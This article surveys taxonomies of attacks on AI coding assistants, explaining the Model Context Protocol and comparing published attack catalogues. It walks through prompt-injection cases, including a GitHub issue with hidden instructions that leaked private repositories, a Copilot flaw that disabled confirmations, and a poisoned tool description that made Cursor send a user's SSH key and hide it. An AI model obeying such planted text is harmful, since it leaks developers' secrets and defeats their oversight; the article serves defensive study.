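# Attack taxonomies for AI coding assistants: tool poisoning, protocol exploitation and the choice of attack surface

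## What a coding assistant reads and who can write it

An AI coding assistant, such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor or OpenAI's Codex CLI, is a language model connected to files, a command shell and other tools that carries out programming tasks for a developer. It reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as source code, bug reports, documentation, web pages and program output, and then acts with the user's permissions. Anyone who can place text where the assistant will read it may therefore be able to steer it. Since 2025, researchers and standards bodies have published taxonomies of the ways to do this.

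*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a review of 78 studies, divides these tools into three generations. From 2020 to 2022, products such as the first Copilot completed code in an editor. Chat-based assistants then wrote code in conversation. Only since 2024 have assistants opened files, run shell commands and browsed the web on their own. The problem began with this third generation. A bad completion did nothing until a person accepted it, but an agentic assistant can, depending on its settings, run a command before anyone has looked at it.

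### The model, its context and its permissions

A coding assistant is built around a language model, which takes a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and produces more tokens. The sequence it works from is called its context window and has a maximum length. Apart from what the model learned in training, its only information about the project comes from the context window, so a file cannot affect its output until the file's text, or a description of it, has been added there.

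A program around the model assembles the context, offers the model a list of tools and carries out its requests to use them. Suppose a developer types "fix the failing login test". The program combines that sentence with the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt), any instruction file in the repository and the descriptions of the available tools. The model first requests a test run. The program runs the tests and adds the resulting error message to the context, as it does with the result of every later request. The model then requests the test file and the login code. A comment in the test mentions a bug report by number, so the model requests that report from the project's issue tracker. It also reads the README, which explains how to start the test database. The error comes from a library that changed in a recent release, so the model fetches the library's documentation from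 the web, edits one line, reruns the test and reports that it passes.

The tools run with the developer's permissions. A shell under the developer's account can normally read whatever that account can read, which often includes SSH keys and cloud credentials, and can push to the same repositories. Connected services extend this access. Maloyan and Namiot point out that the access token a developer gives to a GitHub connector opens every file in the authorised repositories, with no confirmation for each read. Vendors limit these permissions with sandboxes and approval prompts, which developers can often relax. The permissions in force usually cover far more than the handful of files and couple of commands needed to repair the login test.

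### The Model Context Protocol

In the login session, the assistant reaches the issue tracker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to find and call external tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and the latest version of the specification is dated 2026-07-28. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, named a release manager for the next cycle in November 2026, so the next version was still being planned then.

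Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes three roles: host, server and client. The host is the AI application, here the coding assistant. An MCP server is a program that offers something to the host, such as access to the tracker. The host creates a separate client for each server, and that client communicates only with that server. The full conversation stays with the host, and no server should be able to see into another. This isolation protects the conversation from the servers but does much less to protect the model from them, because the host collects what all the clients return, and text from one server can end up in the context a few lines above text from another.

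Servers can offer tools, which are functions the model may ask to call; resources, which are read-only data such as files or database records; and prompts, which are reusable instruction templates. To learn what tools exist, a client sends the message `tools/list`, and the server returns a definition of each. The tracker's might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_issue",
  "description": "Return the title, body and comments of an issue",
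  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "number": { "type": "integer", "description": "Issue number" }
    },
    "required": ["number"]
  }
}
```

Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition may also include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations, which are hints about how the tool behaves. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The server's author writes the whole definition. The host passes the tool and parameter descriptions, which are ordinary prose, to the model to explain what the tool is for, and an attacker who controls the server can put instructions there instead.

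When the model chooses a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, such as `get_issue` and the number 412. The server answers with text, images, audio, structured data or links to resources. Failures also come back as text written by the server, which the specification advises clients to pass to the model so that it can correct its request.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server may change its tools over time, so the definition a developer saw on the first day may not be the one in the context today. The server should notify clients that have subscribed to notices of such changes. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. This is a "SHOULD" rather than a requirement, and the protocol prescribes no particular interface, so whether anyone looks at a call before it runs depends on the host.

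Clients and servers exchange messages in one of two standard ways. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes the local transport, in which the client launches the server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages, one per line, over the standard input and output streams. A local server therefore runs on the developer's machine, usually with the developer's permissions, whatever is written in its tool descriptions. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* describes the other transport, in which the server is an independent process that can handle many clients, and the client sends each message as an HTTP POST request. The operator of a remote server can change its behaviour without accessing any developer's computer.

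Older catalogues predate the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, which removed the opening handshake between client and server and the identifier that HTTP servers could use to track a session. Each request now carries its own version and capabilities. The maintainers made these changes chiefly because developers wanted servers that were more reliable and easier to scale (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Sampling, which lets a server request output from the host's model, is now deprecated but will keep working for at least twelve months (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Clients can still fall back to the old handshake when they connect to an older server, so attacks on the earlier design may still work.

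### Every text in the login session

The table lists everything that enters the context while the assistant repairs the test. It also includes a skill, which the session above did not need. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an assistant loads for a particular kind of task.

| Text | Who can write it | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's vendor | At the start |
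| The developer's request | The developer, and the author of anything the developer pastes in | At the start and with each new message |
| Instruction file, such as AGENTS.md | Anyone whose change the project accepts; for a cloned repository, whoever published it | Usually at the start, as standing guidance |
| Tool description | The server's author or operator, who can change it later | Usually at the start, whether or not the task needs the tool |
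| Skill | The skill's author, or the operator of a server that supplies it | When the task seems to call for it |
| Tool result, such as test output | Whoever wrote the code that ran, including its dependencies; for an MCP tool, the server's operator and the author of the data it returns | After each call |
| Source code and comments | Past and present contributors | When the model opens the file |
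| Issue | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | When the model fetches it |
| README | Contributors; for a library, its maintainers | When the model looks for setup steps |
| Web page | The site's owner, and often its commenters | When the model fetches it |

These categories overlap. The issue reaches the model inside a tool result, so even a non-malicious server run by a reputable company can deliver text written by a stranger. Checking who operates the server shows who wrote the tool description, but not who wrote the data.

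The second and third columns tend to show a trade-off between how easily an attacker can write to a source and how many sessions it reaches. Anyone can open an issue on a public project, but the issue affects only sessions in which the model fetches it. Planting a tool description takes more effort, because the attacker must publish a server and persuade someone to connect it, but the description is then present in every session. The maintainers' roadmap of August 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026), treats this as a problem of context use, because a server with a hundred tools fills the context with their definitions before the user has asked anything. The maintainers plan to have servers reveal their catalogues gradually, which would also change when the model reads many of the descriptions.

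Skills already work that way. ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta in which MCP servers can supply skills to Claude and Claude Code. Claude loads a skill only when it needs it, and the skill updates with the server, so the user doesn't have to install it separately. The operator of one server can then write the inputs listed in three rows of the table.

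Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers by what they can write. Attackers at the lowest level can place content in issues, pull requests, code comments and web pages. Those at the next level can also publish MCP servers, skills or extensions, and those at the highest level can also intercept network traffic. In the login session, an attacker at the lowest level could place content in at least the issue and the web page.

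### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions that the people responsible for it did not intend it to follow. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the main input channel, for example while claiming an administrator's authority. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in content that the model reads during a task, such as the issue about the login test. Direct injection matters less for a coding assistant on a developer's own machine, because the person at the keyboard already has the permissions an attacker would want. It matters more when the assistant is a shared service with more permissions than its users. Pasted text doesn't fit neatly into either category, because an error message copied from a forum arrives through the developer's channel but was written by someone else.

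Indirect injection works because every row of the table reaches the model in one stream of tokens. The markers that assistants use to label the system prompt, the user's message and tool results are also tokens, and how much weight the model gives them depends on its training. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which a value typed into a web form could become part of a command. Programmers fixed it with prepared statements, in which the database parses the command first and receives the value separately, so the value cannot change the command's structure. A language model has no such parsing stage. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be as fully preventable as SQL injection.

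Even perfect labels would not fully solve the problem, because developers want the assistant to follow some of the instructions in files. If the README includes an instruction to start the database before running the tests, the assistant should follow it, and instruction files exist only to give the assistant instructions. The model has to judge which instructions serve the task, and an attacker can word a request so that it appears to serve the task. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack in which a GitHub issue presented access to private files as a step needed to fix the bug.

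Developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user's instructions, and the user's instructions above content from tools, which reduces successful attacks but does not end them. Maloyan and Namiot collect results for six detection systems whose published evaluations put the success rate of attacks below 12 per cent, and in most cases lower. The rates rose to between 78 and 93 per cent when attackers adapted their wording to the particular detector. Their literature search ended in December 2025, so these figures describe an earlier generation of models and detectors. They are still a good reason to ask whether any low rate comes from a test that allowed the attacker to adapt.

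### The terms of an attack

An attacker might open an issue about the login test and include a sentence telling the assistant to copy a deployment credential into its pull request. That sentence is the payload. The issue body is the entry point, meaning the field, file or channel through which the attacker's content reaches the assistant.

The attacker's objective is to obtain the credential. Maloyan and Namiot sort objectives into five classes: stealing data, inserting malicious code, gaining greater privileges, disrupting work and establishing lasting access. Payload, entry point and objective vary largely independently. For example, the same issue could carry a payload meant to weaken the login code, or the theft could begin from a web page instead.

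A system's attack surface is the set of all its entry points, though people also use the term for a named group of them, such as everything that arrives over MCP. Connecting a second server enlarges the surface even if the login test never requires that server. In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) argued that risk is a property of the session and cannot be judged from any single server, since users routinely combine tools from several. It gave most weight to code execution. It said an agent with an unrestricted shell "sits one injected instruction away from exfiltration", whether the shell came over MCP or with the host. In the login session, the tracker brings in the stranger's text, and the shell can read the credential and send it out.

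A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The attack on the login session crosses one when the issue's text enters a context that also holds the developer's request, and another when the model's output becomes a command run under the developer's account. Maloyan and Namiot name four boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, one tool and another, and past and present sessions. They report that 73 per cent of tested platforms fail to enforce at least one. Because they took their attack and defence rates from earlier studies without replicating them, that percentage is better treated as a sign that failures are common than as a measurement.

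The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the attack reached its goal, so a report of the rate needs to state that goal. Suppose that in 100 runs of the login session the assistant opens the credential file in 40 and publishes the credential in 15. The rate is 40 per cent if the tester counts unauthorised reading and 15 per cent if the tester counts only completed theft. Some headline figures are shares of attacks rather than of test runs. Maloyan and Namiot report from MCPSecBench, a benchmark of 17 attack types, that more than 85 per cent of attacks compromised at least one platform. An attack that worked on one platform would count in full towards that figure even if it failed on all the others.

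## How published catalogues classify the attacks

Published catalogues classify attacks by different properties, so one incident can correctly fit several categories. Suppose the malicious issue about the login test works, and the deployment credential ends up in a public pull request. An analyst could file the incident under repository content, because the attacker wrote in the project's issue tracker, or under prompt injection, because the model followed instructions it found in data. A colleague responsible for credentials might call it data theft.

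### The properties that divide attacks

Maloyan and Namiot (January 2026) classify attacks first by entry point, which they call the delivery vector. Other researchers start with the mechanism, the causal step that makes an attack work. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against AI agents of all kinds and sorts 284 attacks into eight classes by mechanism. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) classifies attacks by both root cause and entry point, which gives 25 classes.

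*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou et al., 2025) organises threats by stage of the MCP server's life cycle. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) and the benchmark MCPSecBench (Yang, Wu and Chen, 2025) classify them by affected component, and each distinguishes four attack surfaces.

None of these catalogues classifies attacks by consequence alone, although the consequence is what victims notice first. Maloyan and Namiot leave consequences out of their taxonomy and list them separately as attacker objectives. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists causes and consequences together, so "prompt injection" and "data exfiltration via tool output" each have their own number. It then groups its 38 threats by the kind of countermeasure each one calls for.

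### Maloyan and Namiot's three dimensions

Maloyan and Namiot classify each attack by how the payload reaches the model, what form it takes, and whether it lasts or spreads after the first success.

| Dimension | Class | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vector | Direct prompt injection | Role hijacking; context override; instruction negation |
| Delivery vector | Indirect, through a repository | Rules file backdoor; code comments; issue and pull request poisoning |
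| Delivery vector | Indirect, through documentation | README exploitation; API documentation poisoning; manifest injection |
| Delivery vector | Indirect, through the web | Search poisoning; documentation compromise |
| Delivery vector | Protocol-level, MCP | Tool poisoning; rug pull; shadowing; tool squatting |
| Delivery vector | Protocol-level, transport | Man-in-the-middle interception; DNS rebinding; SSE injection |
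| Modality | Text | Hierarchy exploitation; completion attacks; encoding obfuscation |
| Modality | Semantic | XOXO; implicit instructions; logic bombs |
| Modality | Multimodal | Images; audio; video frames |
| Propagation | Single-shot | None |
| Propagation | Persistent | Configuration change; memory poisoning; system backdoors |
| Propagation | Viral | Repository worms; dependency chain; agent-to-agent spread |

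A rules file backdoor is a set of malicious instructions in a file such as `.cursorrules`, and manifest injection puts them in a package description such as `package.json`. In a rug pull, the server's operator changes a tool after the user has approved it. Tool squatting means publishing a malicious tool under a name close to a trusted one. DNS rebinding redirects requests by changing the address behind a domain name. SSE injection abuses server-sent events, a format for streaming messages over HTTP. Hierarchy exploitation means falsely claiming a higher level of privilege in the text itself. In an XOXO attack, someone rewrites code in a way that preserves its behaviour but changes the assistant's output.

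All three dimensions are useful for classifying CVE-2025-53773, a GitHub Copilot flaw listed in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities. Text in an issue or code comment led Copilot to edit a settings file so that every later tool call ran without confirmation. The delivery vector is the repository, the modality is text, and the propagation is persistent, through a configuration change. A single label would omit one of these facts, and the persistence makes the attack worse than an ordinary injection.

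Maloyan and Namiot say that the dimensions describe the components of an attack and do not sort attacks into exclusive categories. Even so, some of the boundaries are hard to apply. They place tool poisoning in the semantic modality because the instructions work through their meaning. But their definition of that modality refers to attacks that exploit the model's understanding of code, and their example of tool poisoning is a plain English order to read a credentials file, which fits their text modality at least as well.

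The tree also omits malicious skills, although the analysis of skills is one of the paper's declared contributions. It has no entry for a malicious answer from a tool either, since the four MCP entries concern a tool's description, name or later behaviour. Maloyan and Namiot list tool poisoning under "protocol-level attacks", using that phrase more broadly than many security engineers would. A poisoned description breaks no rule of the protocol, whereas intercepting the protocol's messages attacks the connection itself.

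The paper reports 42 attack techniques and 18 defences in its abstract, but 31 and 12 in its introduction. Its taxonomy contains 18 delivery, nine modality and six propagation subclasses, which makes 33, or 34 if single-shot attacks count as an entry. Neither total matches the abstract or the introduction. Adding the subclasses is a doubtful way to count techniques anyway, because some describe how a payload is written and others where it is placed. An attacker could, for example, put a Base64-encoded payload in a README. Maloyan and Namiot repeat the figures 42 and 18 in the abstract of the version in the *International Journal of Open Information Technologies*, so that version does not resolve the discrepancy.

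The abstract also puts the success rate of adaptive attacks against current defences above 85 per cent, but the paper's own table lists rates of 78, 82 and 85 per cent for three of the six detection systems. The paper's rates are best cited from the studies that produced them, mainly MCPSecBench, a report on vulnerabilities in AI code editors called IDEsaster, and an evaluation of defences by Nasr and colleagues.

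### Catalogues built around the protocol

Except for *Agents of Chaos*, the remaining schemes cover only MCP. They describe the protocol in more detail but leave out attacks that reach an assistant through its built-in file reader or browser.

Hou and colleagues divide a server's life into four stages (creation, deployment, operation and maintenance) comprising 16 activities. According to Acharya and Gupta, Hou and colleagues also list 16 threat scenarios and four sources of threat: malicious developers, external attackers, malicious users and security flaws. Classifying by stage suits attacks that depend on time. In a rug pull, for example, a tool is harmless when somebody checks it at deployment but changes afterwards. A defender can tell from the stage that one check at installation won't be enough. Stages are less useful for classifying planted content. Hostile issues, web pages and log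 files all take effect while the server is operating, so the stage alone doesn't distinguish them.

MCPSecBench lists 17 attack types on four surfaces. Because it is meant for testing, an entry is useful only if someone can turn it into a test. Acharya and Gupta complain that the benchmarks MCPSecBench, MCPTox and MCP-SafetyBench use incompatible categories, and they offer their own scheme as a common vocabulary. They collected attacks from 12 papers on MCP security and four general surveys of agent security, merged overlapping ones, and arrived at 23 attack vectors in seven categories.

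Each vector also belongs to one of four surfaces. Seven belong to the tool interface, which consists of tool descriptions, parameter schemas and the values that tools return. Six belong to the server surface, which covers the server's code, authentication and dependencies. Another six belong to composition, which exists only when several servers, tools or agents work together. For example, a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email are each harmless alone, but together they can leak a file. The remaining four belong to transport.

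The seven categories are based on different criteria. "Rug pull and mutation" is based on time, "server trust violations" on a component, and "cross-server data leakage" and "privilege escalation" on consequences. As a result, some categories overlap. Under tool poisoning, Acharya and Gupta list one vector for malicious text in a tool's description and another for malicious text in its return value. Under context manipulation, they list a third vector, prompt injection via a tool, which they define as malicious content in descriptions or return values. Any attack that fits one of the first two also fits the third.

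The paper's comparison of the benchmarks is also inconsistent. According to the text, MCPSecBench fully covers five of the 23 vectors, and no benchmark addresses rug pulls, which are changes made after approval. In the table, however, MCPSecBench has six full marks and a partial mark for such changes.

Shen and colleagues describe their method more fully. They took four surfaces of the protocol (user interaction, client, protocol and server) and asked what an adversary could control, inject, forge or exhaust at each. They compared the candidates with general security frameworks and with earlier work on MCP. Then they kept only the candidates for which they found evidence of a successful attack, in a laboratory or in use. The evidence could be a CVE, a published advisory, a researcher's proof of concept or a report from a registry of MCP servers.

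The 38 threats that survived fall into five categories according to what a defender would have to build:

| Category | Threats | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation and poisoning | 6 | Checks on tool names, descriptions and other metadata |
| Prompt injection and boundary breaking | 6 | Isolation of retrieved content in the host |
| Identity, trust and supply chain | 12 | Signatures, mutual authentication and secure coding |
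| Access control and logic drift | 8 | Policy enforcement and limits at run time |
| Data exfiltration and resource abuse | 6 | Monitoring of data flows and quotas |

This grouping is more convenient than one by attacker technique for assigning work to engineers, but it depends on each threat having a clear place, and a few do not. Shen and colleagues define resource content poisoning (MCP-12) as instructions in files or fetched pages that MCP tools return, and indirect prompt injection (MCP-20) as instructions in external data that the model consumes through MCP tools. It is hard to think of a case that meets only one of these definitions, yet MCP-12 is in the first category and MCP-20 in the second, with different countermeasures. The table of threats puts traditional web vulnerabilities (MCP-09) in the second category, but the description of the categories puts them in the third.

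The list also mixes attacks with weaknesses. A rug pull (MCP-16) is an attack, while missing integrity verification (MCP-27) and "no observability" (MCP-38) are weaknesses that let it succeed and go undetected. A single attack could therefore fall under three entries.

The evidence filter keeps speculation out, but it excludes any attack route that a new protocol version opens until somebody has exploited it. The filter is also difficult to check, because for several threats, such as approval fatigue and interception in transit, the table of definitions cites general guidance rather than a particular attack.

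All of these MCP catalogues describe the protocol as it was before July 2026. Acharya and Gupta, like Shen and colleagues, list session hijacking through the session identifier, an attack that now applies only to servers still using the older version.

### One name for several attacks

Shen and colleagues set out to reconcile terms, noting that one study's "name collision" is another's "shadowing attack". The confusion has outlasted their effort.

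Tool shadowing, in its stricter sense, means using one tool's metadata to change how the model uses another tool. Acharya and Gupta apply the term to a tool that copies the name or description of a legitimate one to receive calls meant for the original. Shen and colleagues also pair shadowing with name spoofing, and number cases separately when the two tools are on different servers. Maloyan and Namiot define the term only as "context contamination". Shaikh and Montaruli use one class for cross-tool reference, in which a poisoned description directs the model to a legitimate tool, and another for semantic shadowing.

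The meaning of "tool poisoning" varies even more. Maloyan and Namiot use it to mean malicious tool descriptions. Acharya and Gupta also include altered parameter schemas, poisoned return values and shadowing. Shaikh and Montaruli use it as the title for all 25 of their classes, including attacks through tool results, resources and notifications, and also for one row of their results. Two published success rates for "tool poisoning" may therefore measure very different attacks. Comparing them requires at least knowing whether each test included poisoned results or only poisoned definitions.

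### Root causes and causal mechanisms

Shaikh and Montaruli mean each of their 25 classes to describe one way an attacker's content reaches the model's context. Several classes correspond to parts of the protocol: tool descriptions, schema fields, annotations, tool results, resources, prompt templates, notifications and streamed responses. Others concern wording, such as a switch to another language, a false claim of authority, a payload split into pieces or a conditional instruction. Still others depend on timing, including rug pulls, escalation over several turns and tools that a server registers during a session.

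They put attacks in separate classes when either the root cause or the entry point differs. Encoded payloads and invisible payloads, for example, both arrive in the tool description, but their root causes differ. An encoded payload uses something like ROT13, which swaps each letter for the one 13 places along, so the model has to decode it. An invisible payload consists of Unicode characters that don't appear on screen but reach the model with no decoding step. The distinction is useful to defenders because a filter that strips invisible characters doesn't stop ROT13 payloads.

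Shaikh and Montaruli map each of their 25 classes to the Common Weakness Enumeration, an older standard list of software flaws. Eleven of them map to the same general entry for injection, so the list is too coarse to distinguish attacks that the newer catalogue separates.

The classes overlap more in practice than the rule suggests. One of the most successful payloads in the language-switch class combines Chinese or German text with markers of authority, although authority spoofing is a separate class. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that their tests for four other classes (streaming, notifications, dynamic registration and semantic shadowing) used tool descriptions that made claims about those mechanisms, not the mechanisms themselves, so the entry point under test was still the description. They report results for the 25 classes under 14 headings, so sometimes only the success rate for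 a larger group is available. One heading, memory poisoning, is not the name of any class.

By contrast, Truong-Le and colleagues use a few broad classes and assign each attack to exactly one. They count "atomic attacks", treating two attacks as distinct only when their mechanism or surface differs materially, or when a difference in access, delivery, insertion, activation or target makes them different processes. A change of wording, victim model or objective alone does not make a new attack.

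| Class | What decides membership | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | The agent treats untrusted data as instructions | 57 |
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | The attacker manipulates a tool or MCP interface | 70 |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | The attack cannot work without poisoned memory or a poisoned document store | 34 |
| Multi-agent attacks | The compromise depends on communication between agents | 18 |
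| Backdoors | A trigger activates behaviour that the attacker implanted earlier | 19 |
| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | The attack exploits execution by an agent of one of these kinds | 24 |
| Agent skills and supply chain | A reusable skill, package or dependency is essential | 51 |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | The attacker alters the agent's goals, task state or plan | 11 |

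The class for computer-use and coding agents does not fit the principle, because it is named after the target. Its definition adds only that the decisive mechanism must exploit that target's execution. It is the only class that mentions coding agents, so readers interested in coding assistants might start there. Its 24 attacks mostly involve running code and commands. Most of the routes into the login session belong to other classes. For example, a poisoned tool description that misleads Cursor belongs to the tool class, and a malicious skill for Claude Code belongs to the supply-chain class.

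Truong-Le and colleagues warn that the numbers reflect what researchers have written about and don't measure how often attacks occur. Some patterns in the numbers also follow from the definitions. For instance, all 19 backdoors activate on a trigger because an attack without one would not have been classed as a backdoor.

### The GitHub issue in six schemes

In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs disclosed an attack that nearly every later catalogue classifies. Maloyan and Namiot call it Toxic Agent Flow. The attacker opens an issue on a public repository and hides instructions in an HTML comment, which is part of the issue's text but does not appear on the web page. When the developer asks the assistant to fix the bug, GitHub's MCP server returns the whole text, and the model reads the hidden request to consult private files as part of the repair. The developer's token also gives access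 to private repositories, so the assistant reads them and puts what it finds into a pull request or an encoded reply.

| Scheme | Place of the attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maloyan and Namiot | Issue and pull request poisoning, under repository content | The attacker wrote in the repository |
| Hou and colleagues | Operation stage, external attacker | The server was running normally and an outsider supplied the text |
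| Acharya and Gupta | Return value poisoning; prompt injection via a tool; capability chaining | The text came back from a tool call, and the leak needed several calls |
| Shen and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection (MCP-20); parasitic toolchain (MCP-17); data exfiltration via tool output (MCP-24) | The entries cover the cause, the combination of tools and the loss |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | Tool result injection | The text entered the context in the answer to `tools/call` |
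| Truong-Le and colleagues | Prompt injection and action hijacking | The agent took data for instructions |

Maloyan and Namiot, and Shen and colleagues, placed the case themselves. The other four rows apply each scheme's definitions to it.

The attack counts as repository content in one row and as a tool result in another because Maloyan and Namiot classify the sentence by where the attacker wrote it, while Shaikh and Montaruli classify it by the protocol message that carried it into the context. If the assistant had fetched the issue with a command-line program instead of through MCP, only the repository label would apply, since no MCP message would have been involved. If a malicious server invented the same sentence and returned it as the result of a weather query, only the tool result label would apply.

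Two attacks can share a label in this taxonomy and require quite different defences. Shaikh and Montaruli assume an attacker who controls an MCP server that the victim has installed. GitHub's server was legitimate and worked as it should when it passed on a stranger's text. Careful vetting of servers may stop the first kind of attack, but it would not have stopped the one that went through GitHub's server.

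Accounts of the incident also differ, and its classification can depend on which account is used. In MCP-38, Shen and colleagues describe a malicious file in a public repository and do not mention an issue. Under Maloyan and Namiot's scheme, a file would belong to a different subclass, perhaps code comments or a README. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes the exposed data as private data "from other users' sessions". Taken literally, that would be a failure to isolate one user from another, which MCP-38 lists separately, and not an attack in which the assistant misuses its own user's token. Anyone who classifies an incident from a summary should therefore check at least who wrote the malicious text, which program fetched it and whose permissions the assistant used.

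### Rules for the difficult cases

The simplest rule is to allow several labels per attack. Shen and colleagues argue that no single entry in any older framework adequately describes the GitHub attack, and they use three entries from their own. Each entry corresponds to a different way the host could intervene, by isolating the issue's text, restricting the combination of tools, or watching for private data on its way out. However, an attack with three labels is counted three times, so the totals measure labels rather than attacks, and an analyst who assigns labels liberally will report higher totals than a cautious one.

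MCPThreatHive, an open-source program, automates this kind of labelling. It collects reports of new threats and uses a language model to assign them MCP-38 numbers. A fixed lookup table then maps each number to the matching categories in two lists from OWASP, a software security organisation. The table prevents the model from inventing OWASP categories, but a wrong MCP-38 number still produces a wrong category. In the published sequence of steps, the model checks its verbal risk rating against its numerical score, but there is no similar check of the MCP-38 number.

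The program also marks the phases of an attack that uses several tools, following a model by Zhao and colleagues. Malicious text first enters through external data, the agent then collects private information with legitimate tools, and finally it discloses that information. These phases describe the GitHub issue attack more clearly than a list of labels does, because they show that the agent first reads the issue, then reads the private repository, and then opens the pull request.

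Truong-Le and colleagues assign each attack to one class, based on its decisive mechanism. A component counts as decisive if the attack could not work without it. They use a separate field to record components that only carried the instructions or were only where the damage appeared. In the GitHub case, the MCP server was not decisive because another program could have delivered the same issue with the same result. The attack did require the model to follow instructions in the issue's text, so it counts as prompt injection.

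A disagreement between the paper's two coders illustrates the rule. A source described a backdoor that took effect while an agent was using a tool. One coder assigned it to the tool class because the misbehaviour appeared during tool use, and the other assigned it to the backdoor class because it depended on a trigger implanted earlier. The person who resolved the dispute chose the backdoor class because the trigger caused the attack and tool use was only the occasion for it.

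The rule gives a less certain answer for a poisoned tool description. Truong-Le and colleagues put this attack in the tool class because the attacker manipulated the interface. But the description works because the model treats text as an instruction, which is how they define prompt injection. If the same sentence appeared in a tool's output, they would classify it as prompt injection. The distinction may be justified, since a description is present before any tool runs and can influence which tool the model picks. Still, the word "indispensable" doesn't determine which class is right, and two careful people could disagree.

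Shaikh and Montaruli give rules for defining classes, as do Shen and colleagues, but both catalogues leave the reader to classify particular incidents. Shaikh and Montaruli separate two classes if they differ in root cause or entry point. Shen and colleagues merge two ambiguous candidates if they share both root cause and attack surface, and split them if the mechanisms differ or if they need distinct mitigations. Because this second rule depends partly on mitigations, a new control that dealt with two threats at once would weaken the case for keeping them apart. Under either rule, the list grows with every new field in the protocol. This is useful in a test plan, where each field needs its own test, but a nuisance in a yearly count of incidents.

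### Whether two people would choose the same class

A taxonomy is of limited use for comparison if two trained people apply it differently. Truong-Le and colleagues had two coders work through the literature independently and measured their agreement before any differences were resolved. Of the 159 attacks that both coders had recorded and classified, they put 125 (78.62 per cent) in the same class. The MCP-38 paper and those by Maloyan and Namiot, Acharya and Gupta, and Shaikh and Montaruli all explain how their lists were assembled, but their accounts of the method include no such comparison.

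Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Truong-Le and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement to be expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here kappa was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The implied chance agreement is about 15 per cent, close to what eight classes of similar size would give. Another field shows why correcting for chance matters. The coders agreed on 98.98 per cent of sources about whether the work had an empirical component, yet kappa was near zero because almost every source had the same answer.

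A kappa of 0.75 is respectable for categories this abstract, but it shows only that the two coders agreed fairly well on the class of an attack once both had identified it. They agreed much less on what counted as a separate attack. One coder found 280 attacks in the literature and the other found 251, but only 164 of the 367 different records, or 45 per cent, appeared on both lists. Truong-Le and colleagues state that the kappa figure leaves this disagreement out. Their final total of 284 came from adjudication, and a different pair of coders might have reached a noticeably different number.

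Agreement was also weaker on some other fields, including which component a safeguard protects, where the coders matched in 40.91 per cent of cases (kappa 0.37). The published table of main fields has no agreement figure for the delivery channel or the insertion point, the two fields that would record the GitHub issue as text written in a repository and delivered by a tool.

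## Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means planting instructions in a tool's description, parameter fields or other metadata so that the model follows them. The name comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), which concerned instructions in tool descriptions that models read but users normally never see. Tool poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection in which the planted text usually reaches the model before the user's first message.

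### From the tool list to the stolen key

Invariant Labs demonstrated the attack on Cursor with a tool that adds two numbers.

1. Cursor connects to a malicious MCP server and sends `tools/list`. The server returns the definition of a tool called `add`. It takes two integers and also a piece of text called `sidenote`, which addition does not need.
2. Cursor puts the definition into the model's context. The description begins truthfully. It then continues with an instruction, labelled as important, to read Cursor's MCP configuration file and the user's private SSH key and to copy their contents into `sidenote`, on the pretext that the tool will not work otherwise. A further instruction is to talk about the mathematics of addition and not to mention the files.
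3. The user asks for a sum, and the model chooses `add`.
4. To fill in `sidenote`, the model has Cursor read both files under the user's account.
5. Cursor asks the user to approve the call to `add`. Even the expanded dialog does not display the full arguments, so the user cannot see the key.
6. The user approves. The client sends `tools/call` with the key among the arguments, and the server's operator now has it. The server returns the correct sum.

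The configuration file is worth stealing because it often contains credentials for other MCP servers.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025), a benchmark for these attacks, recommends that a poisoned description contain a condition, an action and a plausible reason for the action. The `add` tool's description has all three. A reviewer can look for this combination, but honest descriptions sometimes have it too, for example when a tool requires a login call first.

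### Why nobody has to call the poisoned tool

In the addition example, the attacker received the key through the call to `add`. A poisoned tool never has to run if another tool can send the data. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and a malicious server that offers addition. The addition tool's description contained a false technical rule that all email had to go to a particular address. When the user asked Cursor to email someone else, it sent the message to the attacker's address. The interaction log showed only a call to the trusted email tool, and the changed recipient appeared only in the call's arguments.

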